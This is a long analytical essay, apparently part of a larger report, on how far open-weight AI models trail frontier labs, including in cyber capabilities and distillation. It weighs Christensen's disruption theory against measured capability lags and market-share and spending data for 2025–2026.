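The most serious evidence that the theory can forecast comes from Raynor (2011), *Disruption theory as a predictor of innovation success/failure*, which used private data from Intel. According to a review of his book *The Innovator's Manifesto* in the business magazine strategy+business, the data concerned Intel's New Business Initiatives group, which looks for opportunities far from the company's usual work. Disruption theory separated the ventures that succeeded from those that failed better than other theories did. In a follow-up, Raynor had MBA students use different theories to judge business plans taken from pitches to venture capitalists, and disruption theory again did better than the others.

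King describes an Intel study as the closest Christensen and his co-authors came to a quantitative test of the theory, and suggests that it may only show that firms are better at sustaining innovation. The study's design is better than collecting examples after the fact, because the sample includes failures as well as successes. But Raynor, who worked on the study, helped write the theory, and outsiders can't easily check Intel's data. The study also concerns whether a new venture does well, not whether an established company loses its market, and frontier labs are in the position of the established company.

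Christensen's public forecasts did badly in several well-known cases. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower, a Harvard colleague, warned that disk drive makers were ignoring 1.8-inch drives, just as earlier firms had ignored the small drives of their time. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in print, they replied that he was making the mistake they had warned about. Two decades later, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives.

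In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging. X-ray tomography improved too quickly for this to happen, MRI followed it, and ultrasound stayed in specialised uses such as pregnancy scans. Christensen also co-wrote a teaching case about a startup with a camera as thin as a credit card. The startup's managers hoped that large companies would ignore such a modest product, but one noticed it, released a better camera and drove the startup out of the market.

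Christensen's best-remembered forecast, from an interview published in June 2007, was that the iPhone would not succeed. Digitopoly's *Traditional disruption theory and predictions* (2015) explains the reasoning. Apple went after the customers that Nokia and BlackBerry most wanted to keep, with better versions of things their phones already did, such as web browsing and maps. That made the iPhone a sustaining innovation, and in Christensen's theory incumbents win those contests. Christensen later decided that the iPhone was disruptive, but to personal computers and not to other phones. He may have been right, since much computing did move to phones, but he reached that view after the iPhone had succeeded. Whether the iPhone counted as sustaining or disruptive depended on which rival he compared it with, and the comparison he chose in 2007 led to the wrong prediction.

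Statistical studies have given the theory little more support. King and Baatartogtokh reviewed the few that existed and concluded that complete disruptions of Christensen's kind are rare, and that most managers respond effectively to threats. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2011), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 36 technologies in seven markets, paying particular attention to those that at first performed worse than the technology they challenged, as Christensen's disruptors do. Established firms had introduced such technologies as often as newcomers had. These technologies were no cheaper than the ones they challenged, and they rarely brought down the established firms. A technology that fell behind in performance could also regain the lead.

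Many open-weight models really are cheaper than their rivals, so they don't match Sood and Tellis's sample well. The study's findings still count against the idea that a worse product naturally rises to the top of a market.

### Using these results for a new case

Only seven of the 77 cases followed the full sequence. That is good evidence that the sequence is uncommon, because Christensen and Raynor chose cases in which they believed disruption had happened or was happening. The same selection means that the results can't be used as odds for a particular market. They don't give open-weight models a 9% chance of disrupting the frontier labs, and the 48 incumbents that floundered don't give OpenAI a 62% chance of floundering. A forecaster would need a list of every occasion on which a cheap rival appeared, including the rivals that failed and that nobody wrote up.

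The scores are more useful for deciding what to check. Overshoot, where products improve beyond what customers can use, is the part of the theory that fails most often. Anyone who predicts that cheap models will climb from simple work to hard work, as the minimills did, should therefore first show that models already offer customers more ability than they can use. One professor told King and Baatartogtokh that he asks students who see disruption everywhere, "Where is the improvement curve?", meaning one that rises faster than customers can absorb. Some buyers of AI will probably behave like the owners of those office networks and find harder jobs for each stronger model.

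Frontier labs would still be at risk commercially even if their models did not overshoot what customers need. Incumbents floundered without overshoot in at least 31 cases, where scale, old commitments or the number of rivals could have caused their trouble. Amazon, for example, could hurt Borders without Borders' bookshops being better than customers needed. A frontier lab with high fixed costs could likewise get into trouble by losing a modest share of its customers, even if those customers would gladly have used a better model.

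The theory may also fit AI better than it fits the average industry on Christensen's list. He wrote that no other industry in history had changed as pervasively and quickly as disk drives, and King and Baatartogtokh took this as a reason to doubt that the theory would apply elsewhere. But few industries since have resembled disk drives as closely as AI does, because its products become outdated within months and new companies keep entering. Igami's disk drive results are therefore probably a better guide to the labs' behaviour than the 77 cases are. In his data, the companies that never moved to the new product disappeared.

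The theory is least helpful with the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, which compete head-on with the labs. Christensen expected established companies to win such contests, but Nokia lost to the iPhone. With ultrasound and the 1.8-inch drive, the older technology stayed ahead or kept its customers. The outcome depends on how fast each side improves, which the theory cannot predict and researchers have to measure from the models themselves.

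## How far open models trail the frontier

A capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. To measure it, researchers choose a test score and count the months between the releases of the first closed model and the first open model to reach it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reached o1-preview's scores on several tests, on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was 4.3 months.

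The example comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks. On most of them, the analysis set a threshold at every five percentage points. It then measured the time from when the first closed model passed a threshold to when the first open model did, which gave about 110 data points. It left out cases where nobody had tested an important model that would probably have passed the threshold first.

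This method measures how long open developers took to match closed models that are now some months old. It leaves out the newest closed models because no open model has matched them yet. A sudden jump at the frontier doesn't affect the measured lag until an open model matches it.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag using an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 and was about six months behind.

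### General ability

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026, it reported an average gap since January of four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

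The individual model scores behind these averages are very uncertain. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months old by then, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which came out three days later. Taken alone, it would allow almost any lag from eight months to none. Much of the uncertainty is probably common to all the models on the index, which would make comparisons between them more reliable than this range implies, but a change from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind.

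Other general measures also show conflicting trends. By Raschka's measure, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around R1 and has grown since.

### Cyberattack skills

Government testers have concentrated on hacking, because an open model that is good at it can do irreversible harm. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the first comparison from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), was published in July 2026. It puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

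AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated attack. Each short task needed a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, at a level from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The simulated attack was on a company network of about 20 machines and had 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model may stall either when it can't hack the next machine or when it loses track of a long job. AISI also didn't try especially hard to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

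In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch AI's estimate is longer than AISI's partly because Epoch AI counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 had been out since August at the latest. At release, GLM-5.3 was no more than about five and a half months behind GPT-5.4.

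Anthropic's researchers reached a similar estimate by a different method. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote at the end of September that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks without human help, an ability Anthropic had announced in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI's scores are roughly consistent with the estimate, putting GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview.

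AISI's December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), uses three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same. It had warned in July that its estimate might not hold after the unusually large jump that closed models made in April, but open models have now matched that jump in about the usual time.

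### Why the estimates differ

The same model can be two months behind on one test and eight months behind on another. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* measured lags on Artificial Analysis's main index, which relies heavily on well-known benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, runs its own tests. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

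| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, measured by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| Overall assessment, CAISI | 8 months | about 6 months |

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Anyone can read the questions, so a developer may train on them by accident when they appear in text collected from the internet, or may practise on closely similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The authors suspect that closed developers tune their models to benchmarks less,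 because they have more paying customers to learn from, and therefore guess that the lag on real work is longer still.

Some of the difference may come from the testing. Testers usually run Chinese open models on other companies' servers to keep the questions private, and a badly configured server can make a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which could have inflated its own models' scores. Either error would make the lag look longer than it is. I still expect private tests to be closer to the truth, because the difference between eight to ten months and four to six is large and the known errors affect only some of the benchmarks.

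Kimi K3's distance from the frontier varies by task. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to a count by scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A week later, the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a model must build a complete attack from a known flaw. K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A model can be close to the frontier at ordinary programming and far behind at hacking, where its developer may have done less training.

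*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on its chosen mix of agent benchmarks, but that the authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to benchmarks being an imperfect guide.

All these measurements start when a closed model reaches the public, so they leave out models that labs have but haven't released. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic took up to 114 days from finishing a Mythos model to releasing Fable 5 publicly. Open developers also spend time testing and preparing a release, so adding 114 days to the usual lag would overstate the difference. But a government that wants to know how long a new ability will stay inside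 one lab should count from the end of training, which probably gives it several months more than the published lags imply.

### Models that fit on one machine

The lag is longer for models that people can run without a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Qwen 3.5-35B, the small Alibaba model that Dubach compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a more recent example. Epoch AI scored a hosted version at 144.9 on its index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 in April 2025, so by this measure Qwen was at least ten months behind the frontier, about twice as far behind as the best large open models. The index may underrate Qwen, since the range for its score runs from 141 to 151.

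### Why open models stay close without catching up

American labs have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took about 66 septillion arithmetic operations (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros), while training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 septillion. Yet K2.5 scored only two points below GPT-5 less than six months later.

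One explanation is diminishing returns, the starting point of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, suggests that performance may rise with the logarithm of computation. If it does, going from 6 septillion operations to 60 septillion brings the same improvement as going from 60 to 600, at a tenth of the cost. A lab with ten times the computing power would then be one such improvement ahead, and would have to keep spending ten times as much to stay there. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI and is one of their best-known advocates, says they have stayed closer to the frontier than he and many other experts expected.

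Ideas also spread faster than chips. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab pulls ahead with a research advance, then others work out what it did and copy it. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of how it trained the model, so other developers could build on them. Lambert thinks Chinese labs gain a great deal from building openly on one another's work, while American labs share their methods mostly through private conversations.

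Competence also explains some of it. *GLM-5.3*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says such a small model could match leading American ones because Z.ai is very good at building models. The company was founded in 2019 and released its first GLM model in March 2021, well before ChatGPT.

By the time an open model matches a closed one, the closed labs have usually replaced the closed one more than once. In the period from late 2025 that Cloutier and colleagues call the agentic era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average.

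### Distillation

Distillation is a cheaper way to follow a leader. A developer sends the leader's model a very large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model on the answers. These are better training material than most text on the internet because they are already in the right form, such as worked solutions, tidy code, or sensible sequences of steps for an agent. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is disputed.

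In January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. There is little doubt that labs distil one another's models. Lambert, who has no obvious reason to disparage open models, thinks a large part of their ability to keep up probably comes from constant distillation of the best closed models.

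People disagree more about how much distillation still matters. Lambert thinks it is becoming less important as labs rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. If the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, a computer can grade the attempts without a teacher model. He expects open models to stay closest to the frontier in coding because public code is plentiful and answers are easy to check. If he is right, blocking distillation would slow open developers less than it would have in 2024.

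A closed lab can defend itself by looking for accounts that seem to be collecting data, hiding how its model reached an answer, or restricting who may use the model. Each of these defences has limits. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 models from users, partly for competitive reasons, but DeepSeek still matched o1-preview on several tests in a little over four months. Anthropic went further and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. By August, Z.ai had a model that was nearly as good at hacking. Z.ai probably could not have collected many answers from Mythos Preview, but it could have bought answers from GPT-5.5, which was almost as strong and which OpenAI had been selling access to since April. It is unknown whether Z.ai did so, but one lab's restrictions can't do much while another lab sells answers of nearly the same quality.

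Stopping distillation without hurting honest customers is harder still, because a lab sells the same answers that a competitor would want to collect. A company running Claude on a million documents may look like one training a rival model for some time.

Distillation is much better for keeping up with the leading developers than for getting ahead of them. A developer cannot copy a model before getting access to it, and then it has to collect the answers, train and test its own model, and release it. A developer that relied on distillation alone would always be weeks or months behind, and it would have no examples of anything the leader's model could not do. Reinforcement learning removes that limit, since a model can discover solutions that no teacher showed it. But it takes a lot of computing power, and the leaders have more.

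### Will an open model overtake?

Lambert thinks that by far the most likely future is one in which the best open models stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. Every few months, people claim that a new open model has nearly closed the gap. He thinks they are wrong each time because closed models have meanwhile become able to do new and more valuable work. He doesn't rule out open models overtaking closed ones, but he expects that to require a real discovery, such as a way to combine parts of models trained by different groups or a hundredfold fall in the cost of training. He thinks such a discovery is most likely to come from China.

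In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the falling lag of open models to zero on that date. Doubleword then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had hardly changed, at just under five months. Coding accounted for much of the improvement. Its lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks grew somewhat. On 3 December, Raschka's count was 93 days.

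Cloutier and colleagues argue more carefully that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the early era, until July 2024, well over a year after its release. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The time has roughly halved in each era, but there are only three eras, and the result depends on which model starts each one. If they had started the last era with GPT-5.2, its catch-up time would have been six months.

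A shorter lag in months does not by itself mean that open models are closer to the frontier, because leading closed models also came out more often over the same period. During the o1 era, they came out every 120 days on average, so open developers needed a little over two release cycles to catch up. With a release every 51 days, a lag of 4.8 months is nearly three cycles. This does not show that open models have lost ground, since newer releases are often smaller steps.

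FutureSearch estimated in mid-2026 a 35–45% chance that an open-weight model would briefly take first place on a major general index at some point, and a 13% chance that one would hold first place for at least a quarter of the days in 2027. The second estimate is low partly because the median lead lasts about seven weeks, so most closed labs would also struggle to hold first place for 91 days.

An open model could also take first place without anyone catching up, if the company with the best model published its weights. In April 2026, Epoch AI gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 155 points, more than three above Kimi K2.6. If Meta had released the weights then, the measured lag would have shrunk immediately. Meta did publish an open version that October, but by then the best closed models had improved.

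## Where cheap models are taking work, and where the money goes

A model a few months behind the frontier can still be good enough for much of what people use AI for. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the 3.13 quadrillion tokens that developers sent through its marketplace between December 2025 and November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of the tokens in the first week of that period and 78% in the week of 23 November. Nearly three-quarters of the money still went to closed models.

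These shares imply a large price gap. If closed models process 22% of the tokens and earn about 74% of the money, they earn about 3.4 points of spending per point of token share. Open models, with 78% of the tokens and 26% of the money, earn a third of a point. A closed token therefore costs roughly ten times as much as an open one on average, if the token and spending shares cover the same weeks. With open models' token share from two weeks earlier, 73%, the ratio is closer to eight.

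Closed models' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell, but their usage and income there grew. The platform handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Over that period, closed models' weekly usage rose from about 3.7 trillion tokens to about 55 trillion. Total spending on the platform rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed models had received all the spending in January, their income from the platform would have grown about sixfold by late November.

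OpenRouter's business depends on customers being able to switch models easily, and its figures leave out companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic and people who subscribe to ChatGPT. Vercel, which hosts websites and runs a similar gateway for developers, has seen the same shift. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, with under 4% of spending. By August they had 56% of tokens and 14% of estimated spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that they had passed 70% of tokens.

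### What companies buy

The shift is much smaller among companies in general. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that companies were spending $177 billion a year on using AI by September, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 69% of that, up from 50%, so the amount going to them grew from about $16 billion to more than $120 billion.

Menlo's report is based on a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers by the polling firm Morning Consult. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, gives the results for open models. Open models' share of US companies' tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. On average, open models cost $0.13 per million tokens and closed models about $0.70.

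Open models receive a small share of spending because their tokens are much cheaper. For every 100 million tokens, companies pay $2.47 for 19 million open ones and $56.70 for 81 million closed ones, so open models get 4.2% of the total. The price of open tokens had also fallen to about a third of its level a year earlier, which is how open models could gain usage while losing spending share. By the same arithmetic, the price of closed tokens had fallen only slightly, from roughly 80 cents per million to 70 cents.

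Menlo has invested in Anthropic, whose share of company spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in the survey, and apparently in OpenRouter too. Respondents probably know their bills better than their token counts, so the 19% token figure is less certain than the 4% spending figure.

Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, publishes an index based on traffic through its own gateway. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), the index covers more than 10,000 organisations, and open models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November. The index counts only models that Databricks hosts, so open models' true share is lower if customers with their own OpenAI or Anthropic contracts route that traffic elsewhere. Databricks also earns money by hosting models, including open ones.

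| Source | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Closed price as a multiple of open price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | December 2025 to November 2026 | 31% to 78% | about 26% at the end | about 10 |
| Vercel | April to August 2026 | 11% to 56% | under 4% to 14% | about 8 |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2025 to September 2026 | 11% to 19% | 6% to 4% | about 5 |
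| Databricks | July to November 2026 | 7.3% to 30.9% | not published | not published |

In December 2025 Tunguz concluded from OpenRouter's data that closed developers did not need to compete on price, because they had won the customers who pay. Open models have since taken most of the tokens on OpenRouter, but most of the money still goes to closed developers.

### Why most tokens earn so little

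Agents account for most of the growth. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly until it finishes a job, resending the instructions, files and earlier results each time. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human user's, and 99% of the tokens agents used were input. Hosting companies cache the repeated text and charge much less for it. A new input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much.

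In early January, agent use cost more per million tokens than human use, $1.00 against $0.82. By the week of 9 November, agent use cost $0.12 and human use $0.41. Agents then sent 79% of all tokens, up from 19% in December 2025, but accounted for only 54% of spending. Open models' share of tokens overstates how much work they do, because a large part of it comes from agents rereading their own notes.

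Spending share can understate what the closed developers lose. If a company moves a job from a model priced at $1.62 to one priced at 5 cents, the old supplier loses $1.62 in revenue for every 5 cents the new one gains. Menlo's prices set a rough limit on that loss. Suppose companies would otherwise have bought every open token from closed developers at 70 cents per million. They would then have paid those developers $70 per 100 million tokens instead of $56.70, so open models would have cost the closed developers 19% of their potential revenue from these companies. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the work would not have been worth doing at 70 cents, although competition may have held the closed price down.

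The same calculation for OpenRouter implies that closed developers would have earned about four and a half times as much if every open-model token had come from a closed model. That is implausible, because few users would have paid ten times the price to run the same agents. Much of the open traffic there probably exists only because it is cheap.

### Coding

Programming is the largest market for AI applications, at $34 billion a year by Menlo's estimate, and the frontier labs have most of it. Their own coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, grew from about $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Everyone else's coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion.

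Cheap models are nevertheless good enough for a lot of programming. Databricks tests models on coding tasks taken from its own engineers' work. DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3, both open, completed 93.1% of the tasks. Two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, each completed 89.1%, but an average task cost $1.62 with Opus and $0.05 with Luna. A company could therefore have cut its costs on these tasks by switching from Opus to Luna, without leaving the frontier labs. In September 2026, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that a typical agent run with Claude Opus 5 cost about 100 times as much as one with DeepSeek or an earlier version of Luna.

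Databricks' customers have acted on this less than one might expect. In early November, Anthropic had 61.5% of the closed-model tokens on the gateway and 70.1% of the spending on closed models (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). At list prices, those customers paid about 50% more per token for Claude than for other closed models. They may be giving Claude harder work than the benchmark contains. Four models complete about nine in ten of the benchmark's tasks, so it can't show which of them is best at difficult jobs. It's also possible that many companies haven't compared prices yet.

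Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). It moved routine jobs such as code review and summarising documents off OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, which were better than those jobs required. Its AI spending fell by nearly half even as its token use kept growing fast, and the lower price contributed to that growth.

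Cursor, a popular coding tool, trained its own model, Composer 2, starting from Kimi K2.5. Cursor competes with Claude Code and Codex, so it had a reason to stop depending on its rivals' models, and open weights gave it a starting point that no closed lab would sell. Its decision therefore does not show that programmers needed less capability than Claude offered.

### High-volume work

Closed developers have lost the most market share where an application makes very many simple calls. In July, Google's share of the tokens that personal assistants used through Vercel's gateway was less than half what it had been a month earlier, while DeepSeek's had more than tripled. DeepSeek had under 1% of all tokens on the gateway in April, but by July only Anthropic had more. Most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek.

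Google had led in token volume in the first edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, while Anthropic led in spending. A developer that sells large volumes cheaply is most exposed to cheaper competitors. Menlo's survey fits this, since Google's share of company spending on model APIs fell from 21% to 9% in a year. But total spending grew so quickly that Google's income from these customers probably still rose.

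Prices for this kind of work can differ by a factor of more than 50. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to 凤凰网. DeepSeek charges $0.15 and $0.60 for V4.1 Flash, or double that at busy times. In the first full week of November, V4.1 Flash processed about 53 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a quarter of the total.

Lindy, a 25-person AI start-up in San Francisco, is the clearest case of a customer leaving. Its monthly API bill had exceeded its payroll. In June it changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4 and said that its inference costs fell by about 95%. The success rate stayed level and responses became slightly slower. Lindy had been paying Anthropic for ability that made no measurable difference to its product. The remaining 5% goes to Atlas Cloud, the hosting company that rents the model to Lindy, rather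 than to DeepSeek.

### Start-ups and large firms

Software start-ups appear to use open models more than other businesses do. In a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ of about 305 executives at software companies that build AI products, open-source models made up 40% of the application layer (summarised in SaaStr, 2026). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in March that about 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models. That estimate is plausible only if it includes companies that use one for a small part of their work.

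Payment records suggest that few ordinary businesses use cheap open models. Ramp provides company cards and expense software, so it can see what its American customers pay for. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of the businesses that spent anything on AI in June used a model-serving platform, a service that offers open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. This measure misses a company that runs Kimi on its own servers, for example, and includes one that uses a platform only for closed models.

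Among the businesses that do use these platforms, median AI spending in June was $248 per employee, roughly 23 times as high as among all businesses that buy AI. Of the platform users, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded that cheap models were letting these firms do more with AI and were not replacing the American labs. If he is right, open models mostly supplement closed ones, at least among companies that still have a choice.

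Large firms buy mostly from a few closed labs. In a survey of technology chiefs at very large companies, published in January 2026 by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), 78% were using OpenAI's models in their products or operations and 44% were using Anthropic's. In *Databricks sales growth tops 80%*, Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, said large firms want access to the smartest models, "but not for everything", and want simple open models for mundane work. Databricks sells both kinds, but its data on customers are consistent with this. In July 64% of the companies on its gateway had used only one model supplier, and by early November only 28% had. These figures exaggerate the change, because Databricks counts every supplier a company has used since 20 July, even if it tried one only once.

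In August Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, announced an in-house model based on Alibaba's Qwen. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model will review documents, a job that previously ran on Claude. The company's technology chief, Joel Hron, said businesses don't need ever-larger and more expensive models to get useful results. This is close to a description of overshoot, in which products improve beyond what customers need.

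Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms, wanted a stronger model than it could buy. It trained the open-weight model Kimi K3 further on legal work, and the result beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey had built its earlier products on closed models, and OpenAI is one of its investors. It left the frontier models because it could retrain K3 more deeply than a closed model, so a price cut by OpenAI would not have addressed its reason for leaving.

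### Outside the United States

The surveys and payment records mostly cover American buyers, so there is less evidence for other countries. The largest market is China, where companies and consumers use Chinese models, and where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services. The People's Daily figure of more than 500 trillion tokens a day for China is about fourteen times OpenRouter's daily traffic in late November. The frontier labs have almost no customers to lose in China, but they can lose customers elsewhere. Foreign buyers have a reason to be wary, since Nolan reports that the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds. A company in Brazil or Germany that has downloaded an open model doesn't risk losing access that way.

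Cheap models reach some users abroad who would otherwise have no AI at all. In the introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. These are new-market footholds in Christensen's sense, and they don't take sales from frontier labs now. Mozilla campaigns for open software and chose sympathetic examples, but spending figures miss this kind of use.

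### Are the frontier models too good?

The test from Christensen's MIT Sloan article is whether customers will pay more for a better product. In the summer of 2026, most of Anthropic's business customers would not pay Fable 5's price. Nolan reports from Ramp's data that Fable 5, then thought to be the most advanced model on sale, made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there, so its tokens cost about twice as much as Anthropic's others. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending, so it cost slightly less per token than the rest. Businesses readily used the strongest model when it cost no more than the alternatives. Kharazian thinks Fable 5's price has reached the most the market will pay.

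This may be overshoot, but customers who refuse a price could still use the extra ability if it were cheaper, unlike Intel's office workers, who had no use for a faster chip at any price. The growth of agents suggests that demand for AI work is far from satisfied. Companies keep finding more work for AI as prices fall, much as King and Baatartogtokh's experts said customers had found more uses for faster chips.

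Mozilla has a more direct measure, based on estimates from METR, a group that tests how long a task an AI model can complete. It concluded that open and closed models do equally well on tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but that only closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. However, these limits are the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, and a company whose agent fails on half of its eight-hour jobs would clearly benefit from a better one. Overshoot is more likely on the short, simple tasks that Coinbase and Lindy moved, where even the cheaper model rarely fails.

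Companies became more careful with money in late summer. In September, Fortune reported Ramp's finding that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to $0.68. Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, though some of that usage probably went to the labs' own cheaper models rather than open ones. Vercel's average price fell 23.2% in August alone (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

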